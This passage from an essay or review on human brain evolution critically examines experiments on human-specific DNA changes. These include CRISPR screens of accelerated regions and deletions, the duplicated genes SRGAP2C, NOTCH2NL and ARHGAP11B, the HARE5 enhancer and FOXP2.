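Deletions have to be studied in chimpanzee cells, because human cells no longer contain the deleted DNA. In *Mapping cis- and trans-regulatory target genes of human-specific deletions*, Fair, Pavlovic and colleagues (2025) used chimpanzee stem cells that can develop into any tissue. With 170,904 guides, they silenced DNA in 6,358 places where humans have lost at least 50 letters. After ten days, silencing the DNA had a clear effect on growth at 16 of these places. The team then placed guides more densely across 558 of the deletions, including hundreds where only one guide had seemed to have an effect, and found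 38 where silencing the DNA affected growth.

Fair and colleagues then measured gene activity in individual cells for 182 deletions, of which 19 affected growth and 163 had the chemical marks or open DNA typical of regulatory regions. They found 20 deletions that affect a nearby gene. Song and colleagues summarise this as 20 enhancers among 6,358 deletions, but that is not the hit rate, because gene activity was measured for only the 182. One of the 20 also did not behave like an enhancer, since silencing it made the nearby gene more active.

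The experiment by Abeykoon and colleagues came closest to conditions in the developing human brain. They took cortical cells from four human fetuses, at 14 to 23 weeks of gestation, and silenced 50 HAQERs whose DNA was open in those cells. For 17 of the HAQERs, silencing reduced the activity of at least one gene within 500,000 letters. A looser analysis of each guide RNA separately raised the number to 26. Earlier reporter assays had tested five of the 26, and the human version was more active than the ancestral one in four of the five. For these four, there is evidence both that the region controls a gene and that the human changes increased the region's activity.

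### Human and chimpanzee neurons

*Comparative characterization of human accelerated regions in neurons* (Xiekui Cui, Yin Shen and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) tested fewer HARs, but in both species. The researchers grew neurons from human and chimpanzee stem cells and used CRISPR interference on 20 HARs and their chimpanzee counterparts. They chose the 20 because maps of DNA folding and other genomic data suggested that these HARs control genes.

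The abstract, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *Rapidly Evolving DNA May Explain Human Brain Complexity*, highlights three HARs. The human changes in HAR202 alter how strongly several regulatory proteins bind, which reduces the activity of the gene *NPAS3*. Another HAR increases the activity of *PUM2*, which helps stem cells keep the ability to become neurons. In the third HAR, the team tested the changes one at a time with prime editing, a CRISPR method that rewrites chosen DNA letters. They linked a single variant to higher activity of *SOCS2* and more growth of neurites, the projections through which neurons send and receive signals.

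The university's press release, Gadye's *Human Chromosomes Evolved at Hyperspeed to Give Us Better Brains*, reports that human neurons grew several neurites while chimpanzee neurons grew only one or two. Chimpanzee neurons grew more when the researchers gave them human HARs. This is stronger evidence than silencing can provide, because it tests the human sequence itself. But these were young neurons in a dish, and Shen said only that more neurites "could mean" more complex networks. The release also wrongly calls HARs "a big portion of the 1% difference" between the species, when they contain about one in 2,500 of the substitutions that separate humans from chimpanzees.

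### Fused cells

A gene can be more active in human cells than in chimpanzee cells because the DNA near it has changed (a local effect) or because a change elsewhere in the genome has altered the supply of a protein that regulates it (an indirect effect). One local change can indirectly affect hundreds of other genes, so a simple comparison of the two species' cells makes the number of causes look much larger than it is.

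Researchers separate direct from indirect differences in gene activity by fusing a human stem cell with a chimpanzee stem cell, which puts both species' copies of every gene in the same surroundings. If the two copies still differ in activity, the cause must be in the DNA near the gene, whereas a difference that disappears was indirect.

Fair and colleagues used data from fused human-chimpanzee cells to check the deletions they studied. The gene *MRPS14*, for example, is 14.3% less active in human stem cells than in chimpanzee ones. In fused cells, the human copies are 13.1% less active than the chimpanzee copies, so local changes explain nearly all of the difference. Humans have lost a piece of DNA beside this gene, and silencing that piece in chimpanzee cells lowers the gene's activity, so the deletion is a plausible cause.

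Another of their genes, *RPL26*, gave the opposite result. Silencing the DNA that humans lost in chimpanzee cells reduced the gene's activity by a third to a half. But in fused cells, the human copies are about 22% more active than the chimpanzee ones. Other changes near the gene must have more than made up for the loss.

*Uncovering Gene Regulatory Differences between Human and Chimpanzee Neural Cells* applies the fused-cell method to neural progenitors and excitatory neurons, combining measurements of gene activity and open DNA with a CRISPR screen. The method can trace a difference to the region around a gene, but several changes usually lie there, and it doesn't show which one is responsible or whether the difference matters. Other comparisons of brain cells have found thousands of genes with a human-specific pattern of activity, and Song and colleagues caution that most such differences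 are probably neutral, as most sequence differences are.

### How far the screens narrow the list

| Screen | Cells | Effect | Hits | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capra and colleagues | Mouse embryos | Human and chimpanzee versions differ | 5 of 17 active HARs | 29% |
| Whalen and colleagues | Human and chimpanzee neural progenitors | Human and chimpanzee versions differ | 159 of 714 HARs | 22% |
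| Geller and colleagues | Human neural stem cells | Growth | 15 of 409 HARs | 3.7% |
| Fair and colleagues, both growth screens | Chimpanzee stem cells | Growth | 38 of 6,358 deletions | 0.6% |
| Fair and colleagues, gene activity | Chimpanzee stem cells | Activity of a nearby gene | 20 of 182 deletions | 11% |
| Abeykoon and colleagues | Human fetal cortex cells | Activity of a nearby gene | 17 of 50 HAQERs | 34% |

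The shares vary so much partly because the studies chose their candidates differently. Abeykoon and colleagues tested only regions that were open in the tissue they studied, while the first growth screen of deletions tested almost every long deletion that guides could target. Growth is also a narrower test than gene activity, since many genes can become more or less active without changing how fast a cell divides.

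If the results for HARs held across the whole catalogue of 3,171, about 700 would differ in activity between humans and chimpanzees in neural progenitors, and about 120 would affect the growth of neural stem cells. The changes in those 120 would total less than a kilobyte.

There is much less evidence that the changes affect a body or a brain. Song and colleagues count only a handful of human-specific non-coding changes with a firmly established effect of this kind, including those in HARE5, an enhancer that influences brain growth.

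The screens probably miss many changes. Genes often have several enhancers with overlapping effects, so if a screen silences one, the others may keep the gene active. Detecting these enhancers may require disrupting several at once, but most screens test one place at a time. Silencing can also be incomplete. When Fair and colleagues silenced one piece of DNA that humans have lost, the activity of the gene *PLPP1* fell by 18–29%. When they cut the piece out, it fell by 65–76%. Part of the same piece was active in the front of the developing cortex in mouse embryos, yet the piece had no effect on growth in the original screen.

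An enhancer may also work only in certain cells, at a certain age or after a certain signal. Abeykoon and colleagues cite an experiment on cortical progenitors in which 23 HAQERs lay in open DNA under ordinary conditions. The number rose to 37 after the researchers stimulated Wnt, a signalling pathway that influences cell division in the developing cortex. In their own screen, Abeykoon and colleagues found target genes for only five of seven enhancers already known to be active in the forebrain.

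The species of the cell can matter too. *Comparative landscape of genetic dependencies in human and chimpanzee stem cells* (2023) reports 75 genes whose silencing affects growth differently in the two species. A human change may therefore have no effect without other human changes, in which case a test in mouse or chimpanzee cells would miss it.

The screens are most likely to miss small effects. If silencing an enhancer slows growth by 1% per division and the cells divide ten times, the guide will be only about 10% rarer at the end, a difference easily lost in the noise of a large screen. Selection, however, can act on differences of this size over thousands of generations. So if human intelligence is highly polygenic, the screens will find the few changes with large effects and miss most of the rest.

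Screens can also overcount the changes that have an effect, because a guide may act in the wrong place. Fair and colleagues found that guides with four Gs in a row near the middle were up to five times as likely as others to affect growth, and excluded them from their later analysis. Abeykoon and colleagues saw one guide cause the same dramatic response in macaque cells as in human cells, although its intended target is different in macaques.

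Even a real effect on gene activity may have no consequence for the animal. Whalen and colleagues found that many HARs contain some changes that raise enhancer activity and others that lower it, perhaps because later mutations compensated for earlier ones. A reporter assay that tests such changes separately will show an effect for each, even if together they leave the enhancer about as active as it was in the common ancestor.

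## Experiments on duplicated genes: SRGAP2C, NOTCH2NL and ARHGAP11B

Mass screens work poorly on recently duplicated genes because a guide that matches one copy usually matches the others too. Biologists have therefore studied these genes a few at a time. Three of them, *SRGAP2C*, *NOTCH2NL* and *ARHGAP11B*, are among the most thoroughly tested genetic changes in the human lineage.

*Developmental mechanisms underlying the evolution of human cortical circuits* (Vanderhaeghen and Polleux, 2023) links human cognitive abilities to the size of the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, and to the connections within it. *SRGAP2C* mainly affects the connections, while *NOTCH2NL* and *ARHGAP11B* affect how many neurons the cortex produces.

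### SRGAP2C, a fragment that blocks its parent

All mammals have the gene *SRGAP2*, whose protein bends cell membranes and influences how neurons move and connect. In humans it is called *SRGAP2A*, because we also have partial copies. *SRGAP2A* has 22 exons, the segments of a gene that remain in the finished RNA. According to *Complex intrachromosomal rearrangement in 1q leading to 1q32.2 microdeletion*, a duplication about 3.4 million years ago copied the first nine, creating *SRGAP2B*. Duplications of *SRGAP2B* then produced *SRGAP2C* about 2.4 million years ago and *SRGAP2D* about a million years ago. Neanderthals also had *SRGAP2B* and *SRGAP2C*, but the other great apes have neither.

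Charrier, Joshi and colleagues (2012), in *Inhibition of SRGAP2 Function by Its Human-Specific Paralogs Induces Neoteny*, worked out what the SRGAP2C protein does. SRGAP2A, the protein made by the parent gene, has 1,071 amino acids, and SRGAP2C has 459. The first 452 amino acids of SRGAP2C correspond to the start of SRGAP2A, and the last seven come from DNA that the parent gene leaves out of its finished RNA. SRGAP2A molecules work in pairs, and SRGAP2C can pair with a full-length SRGAP2A. In a standard laboratory cell line, SRGAP2A made cells grow thin protrusions. SRGAP2C did not, and it blocked this effect of SRGAP2A when both proteins were present.

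The fragment differs from the start of SRGAP2A in two ways that might explain this. It lacks 49 amino acids at the end of the region used for pairing, and five of its arginines were later replaced by other amino acids. Charrier and colleagues tested these differences separately. Either one stopped the pairing region from producing protrusions, but only the loss of the 49 amino acids enabled it to block SRGAP2A. The gene's main effect therefore came from where the copied stretch happened to end. The later substitutions may have strengthened that effect, since SRGAP2B lacks them and, according to *Human-Specific Genes, Cortical Progenitor Cells, and Microcephaly*, is less potent than SRGAP2C.

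The team then put *SRGAP2C* into neurons in mouse embryos. The neurons reached their destination in the cortex sooner, much as neurons do when researchers reduce the mouse's own SRGAP2. After birth, the neurons' dendritic spines, the small projections where a neuron receives most of its excitatory signals, matured more slowly. The spines also became longer and more densely packed, as they are in human neurons. *SRGAP2 and Its Human-Specific Paralog Co-Regulate the Development* (Fossati et al., 2016) extended the work to inhibitory synapses, where signals make a neuron less likely to fire.

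### Mice that learned a texture task

More spines could mean more connections from the same places or from new ones. Schmidt, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *A human-specific modifier of cortical connectivity and circuit function*, traced the sources with a modified rabies virus that passes from a neuron only to the neurons sending it signals. They infected a few neurons in the part of the mouse cortex that processes touch from the whiskers and counted the labelled source neurons per starting neuron. In seven mice with *SRGAP2C*, the starting neurons received more input from other parts of the cortex than in ten ordinary mice. Input from deeper parts of the brain did not differ between the groups.

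The neurons also responded differently to touch. When the researchers vibrated the whiskers, 34% of the recorded neurons became more active in the *SRGAP2C* mice, compared with 23% in ordinary mice. A computer program could also detect the vibration more accurately from the activity of the *SRGAP2C* neurons than from that of ordinary neurons.

In the learning test, the mice had to lick left or right for a reward, depending on whether a rough surface had grooves 0.2 mm or 2 mm apart. They had one session a day for 50 days. Average accuracy rose by about 0.57 percentage points per session in the *SRGAP2C* mice and 0.39 in the ordinary mice. By the end, 89% of the 18 *SRGAP2C* mice had reached 75% accuracy, compared with 60% of the 20 ordinary mice.

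The last comparison is fragile. If the gene made no difference, a gap this large would have a 4.3% probability by the researchers' test, and one more failure among the *SRGAP2C* mice would have raised that to about 11%. But two separate groups of mice gave similar results, and the *SRGAP2C* mice also learned faster in an easier training phase, in which the reward alternated between left and right. The textures were present in that phase too, so it is unclear whether the mice felt the surfaces better or learned the rule faster.

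### Monkeys with the human gene

Mouse brains differ greatly from ape brains, so Meng, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Brain developmental and cortical connectivity changes in transgenic monkeys*, put *SRGAP2C* into macaques. They injected eggs with a virus carrying the gene, implanted the embryos in surrogate mothers, and later bred from one of the males. This produced eight live monkeys and seven fetuses for study, with one to six copies of the gene at random places in the genome.

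The team scanned the brains of four of these monkeys and four ordinary ones from the age of three months to three years. The *SRGAP2C* monkeys had smaller brains at three months, when their bodies were also lighter. Their brains were still growing at three years, when the ordinary monkeys' brains had already reached their peak size. Human brains also develop slowly, so this fits the idea that *SRGAP2C* helps prolong development.

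The results for spines were less consistent. In the touch region of the cortex, the *SRGAP2C* monkeys had more spines, all of the thin, immature kind. In the prefrontal cortex, which supports planning and is more relevant to human intelligence, spine density did not differ significantly. These comparisons involved two monkeys of each kind. The statistical test treated each of the seven to nine dendrites (a neuron's receiving branches) per monkey as an independent observation. Dendrites from the same animal are not independent, so the test overstates the certainty of the differences.

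In one manual task, the monkeys had to take food from five holes of different widths. The *SRGAP2C* monkeys were slower than ordinary monkeys at three to four years old but faster and more successful at seven to eight. When food was behind a transparent barrier, they were also less likely to reach straight for it instead of going around. Meng and colleagues interpret this as a sign of enhanced cognition. However, the *SRGAP2C* monkeys also switched less often between resting and moving about, so a general change in activity could explain why they reached less impulsively. With only four animals, it is also hard to rule out individual differences.

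### Human neurons without the copies

Adding a human gene to an animal shows what the gene can do. Researchers can test whether it is needed by removing it from human cells. *Synaptic neoteny of human cortical neurons* reports that human neurons transplanted into the mouse cortex normally keep their slow pace of development. Reducing the activity of *SRGAP2B* and *SRGAP2C* made their synapses develop much faster.

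The experiment also revealed a link to *SYNGAP1*, an important gene in intellectual disability and autism. The SRGAP2A and SYNGAP1 proteins limit each other's accumulation at the synapse. The human copies reduce the amount of SRGAP2A, so more SYNGAP1 accumulates and the synapse matures more slowly. Neurons with only one working copy of *SYNGAP1* can mature too early. According to *Exploring the singularity of human neurons*, reducing SRGAP2A in such neurons restored SYNGAP1 at the synapse and corrected the fast development.

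This is better evidence that *SRGAP2C* and its sister copy help set the human pace than the mouse and monkey studies provide, because all the other human genes were present. Both proteins in this balance are much older than the human lineage, but the human copies shift the balance, and other changes may shift it too. *The effect of human-specific genetic variants on neuronal spinogenesis*, from 2026, lists six other genes that affect spines and have human-specific variants with unknown effects.

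### NOTCH2NL, a broken gene repaired

Neurons do not divide, so the number in the cortex depends on the neural progenitors that produce them. Early in development, a progenitor can divide into two progenitors. Later, progenitors start to produce neurons, and the supply of progenitors eventually runs out. One extra round of the early divisions doubles the number of progenitors, so a slight delay in the switch to producing neurons can greatly increase the number of neurons.

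Notch signalling, which is common to all animals, helps to control this delay. A Notch receptor on one cell binds to a protein such as DLL1 on a neighbouring cell, and this signals the first cell to remain a progenitor. DLL1 in the first cell, however, blocks that cell's own receptors. *Evolving Roles of Notch Signaling in Cortical Development* explains that the NOTCH2NL protein interferes with this blocking, which strengthens the signal.

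*NOTCH2NL* came from a partial duplication of the receptor gene *NOTCH2*. *Genetic diversity and regulatory features of human-specific NOTCH2NL duplications*, also from 2026, describes a copied stretch of about 70,000 letters. It contains the first four exons of *NOTCH2* and a fifth made from DNA that *NOTCH2* leaves out of its finished RNA. Chimpanzees and gorillas have versions of the duplication that do not work, so it is older than the human lineage. According to *Keeping the balance*, our ancestors also had a nonworking copy, which became functional again and then multiplied. This probably happened through gene conversion, in which a cell repairs one stretch of DNA by copying from a similar one. The intact *NOTCH2* gene nearby would have supplied the missing part. People now have three working versions, *NOTCH2NLA*, *B* and *C*, whose proteins differ by only a few amino acids.

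One of the teams that discovered the gene's role searched for it systematically. UC Santa Cruz Genomics Institute's *Human-Specific Genes Implicated in Brain Size* describes how Pierre Vanderhaeghen and colleagues read the RNA in human fetal cortex at 7 to 21 weeks of gestation. They found 35 genes, in 24 families, that are specific to humans and their immediate ancestors and appear to code for proteins. They then tested nine of the families in developing cells.

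Three groups published results on *NOTCH2NL* in 2018, and *Transcriptional Regulators and Human-Specific/Primate-Specific Genes in Neocortical Neurogenesis* compares them. When researchers added the gene to human progenitors in a dish, each progenitor produced a larger group of cells and eventually more neurons. Others deleted the gene from human brain organoids, which are small pieces of brain-like tissue grown from stem cells. These organoids were smaller, and their progenitors turned into neurons too early. Both results are consistent with *NOTCH2NL* delaying the change from progenitor to neuron.

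The experiments in mouse embryos agree less well. Both groups found that the gene increases the number of progenitors, but one found more of those that line the fluid-filled spaces of the brain, while the other found more of a different kind that divides farther out.

### People with missing or extra copies

*NOTCH2NL* lies in 1q21.1, an unstable part of chromosome 1. Some people are missing a stretch of this region on one of their two copies of the chromosome, and others have an extra copy of the stretch. Based on figures in *Keeping the balance*, about one in 3,700 participants in UK Biobank, a large study of adult volunteers, has the deletion and one in 2,300 has the duplication. The review *Unraveling mechanisms of human brain evolution* reports that 72% of people with a deletion have an unusually small head and 42% of people with a duplication have an unusually large one. These percentages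 may be too high for carriers in general, since people with symptoms are more likely to have a genetic test.

This is the only evidence on any of the three genes that comes from whole human brains, and the effect is in the expected direction. But *Evolving Roles of Notch Signaling in Cortical Development* goes too far in attributing the changes in head size to *NOTCH2NL*, because the deletions and duplications include other genes, some of which also expanded in the human lineage. *A dyad of human-specific NBPF14 and NOTCH2NLB orchestrates cortical progenitor abundance* reports tests of one of these, *NBPF14*, alone and together with *NOTCH2NLB*. *NBPF14* also affected the number of progenitors, and the paper describes it as a likely contributor to the differences in head size.

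The evolutionary timing doesn't help to separate the two. *Paired involvement of human-specific Olduvai domains and NOTCH2NL genes* argues that the *NBPF* genes expanded within the past three million years, the same period that others have proposed for *NOTCH2NL*.

There is no sign that the additional copies make people more intelligent. Duplications and deletions both increase the risk of autism and schizophrenia. If more *NOTCH2NL* does produce more neurons, a brain must also need other things to make good use of them.

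### ARHGAP11B and one changed letter

*ARHGAP11B* arose about five million years ago as a partial copy of *ARHGAP11A*. The original gene's protein helps switch off Rho, a molecule that controls the shape of cells. The copy lacks this ability but gained a different one through a single C-to-G substitution.

The new letter created a splice site, which marks where the cell cuts the RNA before making protein. As a result, the cell drops 55 letters. Because 55 is not a multiple of three, the cell reads every later triplet out of step, and the protein ends in a sequence of 47 amino acids that the parent gene's protein doesn't have. The protein acts in the mitochondria, the structures that supply a cell with energy. *Genes and Mechanisms Involved in the Generation and Amplification of Basal Radial Glial Cells* reports that the gene's effect on progenitors depends on this splice site.

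These progenitors are basal progenitors, which divide some distance from the brain's inner surface. Biologists think one type, basal radial glia, was especially important in the growth of the primate cortex. Two days after researchers introduced *ARHGAP11B* into the brains of mouse embryos, the brains had more basal progenitors, but mostly of a type that soon turns into neurons. Some of the brains also developed folds, which mouse brains normally lack.

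Ferrets already have a folded cortex and many basal radial glia. *Human-specific ARHGAP11B induces hallmarks of neocortical expansion in developing ferret neocortex* (Kalebic, Gilardi and colleagues, 2018) reports that the gene greatly increased the number of basal radial glia. The ferrets also produced neurons for longer and had more of them in the upper layers of the cortex, which form many of the connections between cortical areas. The gene therefore increased a different population of cells in each species, depending on which cells the species already had.

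In 2020, Michael Heide and colleagues tested *ARHGAP11B* in fetal marmosets, small monkeys with an almost smooth cortex. The gene made the cortex larger and caused it to fold. The researchers ended the pregnancies before birth, so the experiment gives no information about behaviour.

The experiments that most closely reproduce the evolutionary change used organoids grown from chimpanzee and human cells. In *Human‐specific ARHGAP11B ensures human‐like basal progenitor levels in hominid cerebral organoids*, adding *ARHGAP11B* to chimpanzee organoids doubled the number of basal progenitors. Interfering with it in human organoids lowered the number to the chimpanzee level. In another experiment, the researchers removed both *ARHGAP11B* and its parent gene, *ARHGAP11A*, from human organoids and then restored one or the other. The number of basal radial glia depended on *ARHGAP11B*, not *ARHGAP11A*.

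The paper concludes that *ARHGAP11B* is necessary and sufficient for the high number of basal progenitors in the human fetal cortex. The evidence for this is good in organoids. But if the gene accounts for the whole difference between the species in progenitor number, then *NBPF14*, *NOTCH2NL* and the enhancers account for none of it. These changes may depend on each other, so that removing any one of them cancels most of their joint effect. Or organoids may reproduce only part of the difference. Either way, effects measured one gene at a time can't simply be added up.

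### The wider survey

The three genes were among the first that biologists could study, and many others may matter. *Evolution and cell-type specificity of human-specific genes preferentially expressed in progenitors* describes 15 human-specific genes especially active in the progenitors of the fetal cortex. Most arose by duplication. An exception is *FAM182B*, in which a single substitution removed an early stop signal and allowed the gene to encode a protein of 152 amino acids. This does not show that the protein does anything useful.

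Daniela Soto, Megan Dennis and colleagues produced a much larger list in 2025, described in UC Davis Genome Center's *Finding Human Brain Genes in Duplicated DNA*. They used the first complete human genome to find duplicated genes, then kept those that are active in the brain, present in all the people they checked, and similar from person to person. About 250 gene families met these criteria. They tested some of these in zebrafish by deleting genes and by adding the human duplicates. One duplicate, *GPR89B*, led to a slightly larger brain, and another, *FRMPD2B*, altered signalling at synapses.

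The survey lists candidates, and the tests so far provide little evidence about human brains. Zebrafish have no layered cortex, so the experiment can show that a gene affects brain growth in general but not what it does to the human cortex. The 250 families are also far more than the ten that had passed Dennis and colleagues' stricter test by 2017.

*Influence of cis-regulatory elements on expression divergence in human segmental duplications* (2026), by some of the same researchers, found that the human-specific copy is usually less active than the original. The researchers also ran a reporter assay on 7,760 pieces of DNA from duplicated regions and the matching chimpanzee regions. Of the human–chimpanzee pairs that showed any activity, 35% differed between the species in cells from a nerve tumour, and 11% did in a line of blood cells.

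Where two human copies of the same piece differed in activity, the difference was usually small, typically 13% in the nerve-tumour cells and 20% in the blood cells. One exception was a piece of regulatory DNA in *SRGAP2C*, which had only about a third of the activity of its counterpart in the original gene, *SRGAP2A*. Yet Charrier and colleagues had found more *SRGAP2C* RNA than *SRGAP2A* RNA in human neurons after five weeks in a dish, so this piece can't determine the gene's overall activity. The researchers suspect that the DNA surrounding a new copy often matters more than changes within it.

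The *TBC1D3* family shows how much a gene's activity can depend on the DNA around it. Biologists think these genes helped expand the frontal cortex, but the number of copies on a single human chromosome ranges from three to 39. According to *NPEPPS segmental duplication drives position effect expression of TBC1D3* (2026), one copy at the edge of the cluster accounts for 45–96% of the family's activity. This copy is so active because an older duplication put the start of another gene, with its regulatory DNA, next to it. Most of the other copies make little difference to the total, though each adds many letters to a genome comparison.

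The older duplication happened about 8.9 million years ago, before the human and chimpanzee lineages split. Gorillas and the ancestors of chimpanzees and bonobos later lost the arrangement independently. If we compared humans only with chimpanzees, we could therefore mistake it for something that humans gained.

### Why so few bits can do so much

An instruction to copy a stretch of DNA takes about 82 bits. The *SRGAP2* copies need three such instructions, *NOTCH2NL* needs one for the repair and three for its later duplications (one of which produced a copy that doesn't work), and *ARHGAP11B* needs one. The five arginine changes and the new splice site take about 20 bits each to specify within the copied DNA. The total is just under 800 bits, or 100 bytes. This leaves out all the other mutations in the copies, some of which may matter.

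The experiments therefore support part of the argument from a small genetic difference. A hundred bytes of edits can slow the development of synapses, change where a neuron gets its input and increase the number of progenitors.

But those edits work only because the genome and the embryo already contain nearly everything the new genes need. *SRGAP2C* lowers the amount of a protein that all mammals have. *NOTCH2NL* strengthens a signal that progenitors already respond to, and *ARHGAP11B* causes more divisions in cells that were already dividing. If there were no *NOTCH2* to copy, the 70,000 letters of *NOTCH2NL* would take 17.5 kilobytes to write out. The resulting protein would also do nothing in a cell without Notch receptors.

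The three genes change the amount or timing of processes that the common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees already had. In this respect they resemble the regulatory changes that King and Wilson proposed in 1975, although the genes code for proteins.

The small number of bits also leaves out other genetic changes that may have been needed for a stronger Notch signal to be useful. The signal was useful only if the mother could carry a child with a larger head, the body could feed a larger brain and the additional neurons could form working circuits. Any genetic changes that made these things possible belong in the total.

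### Objections to the experiments

Many of the animal experiments used unnatural amounts of the human protein. Schmidt and colleagues controlled *SRGAP2C* in mice with a strong artificial promoter, the stretch of DNA where a cell starts copying a gene into RNA. Most of the monkeys had at least three copies of the gene, whereas a person has two, one from each parent. Meng and colleagues found no relation between the number of copies and brain structure, but they had too few monkeys to detect a moderate one. Researchers have avoided this problem by removing or blocking each of the three genes in human cells. But those experiments measured synapses and progenitors, so they do not support the results on learning and movement.

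The other genes in the animal can also change the result, as the experiments with *ARHGAP11B* in mice and ferrets show. A human gene may have no effect in a mouse because the human genes it works with are missing, or it may have an effect that it never had in our ancestors. The right genetic background would be that of the common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees, which no longer exists. Chimpanzee organoids are the nearest substitute, but they lack a body, experience and the normal connections between brain regions.

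The link between these changes in cells and intelligence has the weakest support. *Human-specific genetic hallmarks in neocortical development* (Tynianskaia and Heide, 2024) describes the larger and more folded human brain as an essential foundation for advanced cognition. This is plausible, but the behavioural evidence is limited. Xing and colleagues reported in 2021 that mice with *ARHGAP11B* had a larger cortex and a more flexible memory. The evidence for *SRGAP2C* is that mice with the gene were more likely to learn to tell two rough surfaces apart, and a few monkeys with it became quicker at picking up food. Some ordinary mice and monkeys succeeded at the same tasks, and no animal in these experiments acquired an ability that its species normally lacks.

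## Experiments on single changed enhancers and proteins

The duplicated genes gave humans proteins that apes lack, but most differences between the genomes are single-letter changes in DNA that both species share. To test such a change, researchers can put the human version into an animal or a chimpanzee cell, or the chimpanzee version into a human cell. They have done this in detail at only a few places in the genome, the best known being the enhancer HARE5 and the genes *FOXP2* and *NOVA1*.

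### HARE5 in the first mouse study

In *Human-Chimpanzee Differences in a FZD8 Enhancer Alter Cell-Cycle Dynamics*, Boyd, Skove and colleagues (2015) looked for a human accelerated region (HAR) that affects the growth of the cortex. *Can a few non‐coding mutations make a human brain?* describes their search. They started with nearly 2,700 HARs and kept 106 that had the chemical marks of an enhancer in developing neural cells. Six of these lay near genes likely to help build the cortex, and three of those six were active in the cortex of mouse embryos. The team chose HARE5 because it was active in all 15 embryos they examined and because its nearest gene, *FZD8*, makes a receptor for Wnt signals, which influence cell division.

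HARE5 is 1,219 letters long. The human and chimpanzee versions differ at 16 letters, of which ten changed in the human lineage and six in the chimpanzee lineage. *FZD8* is more than 300,000 letters away, but the DNA folds so that the two touch. Boyd and colleagues detected this contact in the cortex of mouse embryos but not in the liver, where neither the enhancer nor the gene is active.

Researchers joined the human and chimpanzee versions of HARE5 to a reporter gene in mice. The human version became strongly active about half a day after the cortex started to form, when the chimpanzee version was still weak. Two and a half days later, the human version produced 10 to 30 times as much reporter RNA as the chimpanzee one.

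To see whether this affects the brain, the team gave mice an extra *Fzd8* gene controlled by either the human or the chimpanzee version of HARE5. Neural progenitors took about 12 hours to divide in ordinary mice and in mice with the chimpanzee version, but about 9.2 hours in mice with the human version. Shortly before birth, the mice with the human version had a cortex 12% larger in area, and one group of neurons in it was 14% denser.

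The faster division can't have lasted long or involved every progenitor. If all of them had kept dividing in two at these speeds, the mice with the human version would have had 2.3 times as many progenitors after two days. It is also unclear whether the same thing happens in apes. According to *Unraveling mechanisms of human brain evolution*, biologists don't expect the speed of cell division to differ dramatically among apes, and humans probably produce more neurons by starting with more progenitors and continuing for longer.

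*Can a few non‐coding mutations make a human brain?* raises several objections to the design. The mice had more *Fzd8* than normal because they carried the new gene in addition to their own. Nobody knew how many copies each mouse had or where in the genome they were inserted, and both can change a gene's activity. The chimpanzee version might also have become weaker since the split, rather than the human version stronger. The review recommends testing mice with the human sequence at HARE5's natural site, though it describes the editing there as likely to be very difficult.

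### HARE5 at its natural site

Ten years later, Debra Silver's group, which had led the first study, made such mice. In *A human-specific enhancer fine-tunes radial glia potency and corticogenesis* (Liu, Mosti et al., 2025), they replaced the mouse's own HARE5 with the human version and changed nothing else in the genome. The cortex was again larger and had more excitatory neurons. The progenitors made more copies of themselves early in development and more neurons later.

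The enlargement was much smaller than the 12% in the first study. Nature's *Peer Review File* (2025) contains the referees' reports on the version first submitted. One referee put the enlargement at 2–3% and another at about 6%. The difference was statistically significant in adult mice, even after the team adjusted for body weight, but not in newborns. Mice that lacked one or both copies of their own HARE5 had brains 5–10% smaller than normal, so this enhancer promoted brain growth long before the human changes strengthened it.

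The human version also made activity in different regions of the adult cortex less correlated, which Liu and colleagues describe as greater functional independence. A referee suggested that the lower correlation could instead reflect a loss of connections. The team then counted synapses in one area and found no overall change, but acknowledged that each neuron might have fewer synapses because there were more neurons.

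The mouse experiment compares the human sequence with the mouse's, while experiments in cells compare it with the chimpanzee's. Liu and colleagues traced the stronger activity to four human-specific letters. When they put the chimpanzee letters there in human cells, the neural progenitors divided less and their Wnt signal weakened. According to Song and colleagues, Liu's team also made the reverse change in chimpanzee cells, and together the experiments showed that HARE5 controls *FZD8* in progenitors.

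Editing in both directions is a strong test because the edit in human cells shows whether the human letters are needed, and the edit in chimpanzee cells shows whether they can act without the other human changes.

Each of the four changed letters also raises the enhancer's activity when tested alone, whereas in many other HARs some changes raise activity and others lower it. One referee noted that this might mean selection favoured each change, but the evidence is weak, since four random changes would all shift activity in the same direction one time in eight.

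Describing the four changes takes about 73 bits: 31.4 to locate the enhancer, 36.4 to say which four of its letters changed, and 5 for the new letters. A duplication takes 82. If brains grew by independent steps of this size, tripling their size would take 19 steps of 6% or about 45 steps of 2.5%, and describing all 45 would take only about 400 bytes. The calculation is crude because it treats the area of a mouse's cortex as if it were the volume of an ape's brain and assumes that each step works as well as the last. It also covers only size, but it shows that a large brain could come from many small changes and still have a short description.

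### FOXP2 and the speech disorder

*FOXP2* became famous in 2001, when researchers found a mutation in it that caused a speech disorder in 15 members of one family. Fisher (2019), in *Human genetics*, recounts what followed. Simon Fisher was an author of the 2001 study and of one of the two 2002 papers that proposed a role for the gene in recent human evolution.

Affected family members have trouble making the rapid sequences of movements that fluent speech requires, and trouble producing and understanding language. Doctors have since found dozens of other mutations in the gene. Losing one of the two working copies can severely disrupt speech but affects general cognitive skills less.

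None of these mutations is one of the two amino acid changes that separate the human protein from the chimpanzee's. They show that people need a working *FOXP2* to speak normally, but not that a change in the gene made speech possible. Mice, birds, reptiles and fish all have similar versions of the gene. According to a review titled *FOXP2*, one of the two human changes also arose separately in some carnivores and bats, while whales, which learn their calls, have neither.

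### The recent sweep that later data did not support

The 2002 papers also reported signs that selection had acted on *FOXP2* within the past 200,000 years, roughly the age of our species. When a useful variant spreads quickly, the DNA around it spreads too and replaces the other versions in the population. Variation in that region then builds up again through new mutations, which are rare at first. A statistic called Tajima's *D* compares the number of positions that vary with the average number of differences between two people, and an excess of rare variants makes it negative.

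The first difficulty came in 2007, when researchers found both amino acid changes in Neanderthal DNA. The changes are therefore probably older than the common ancestor of Neanderthals and modern humans, who lived at least 400,000 years ago. Some biologists proposed that selection had instead acted on a more recent change nearby.

Atkinson, Audesse and colleagues (2018), in *No Evidence for Recent Selection at FOXP2 among Diverse Human Populations*, then repeated the test with hundreds of genomes. The original study had examined part of the gene in only 20 people, most of them not African. *D* was again unusually negative when they pooled people in proportions similar to the original study's, but it was normal when they analysed Africans and Eurasians separately, so the mixture had produced the signal. African populations have more genetic variation, so including a few African genomes in a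 mostly non-African sample adds many variants that look rare only because the sample has so few Africans.

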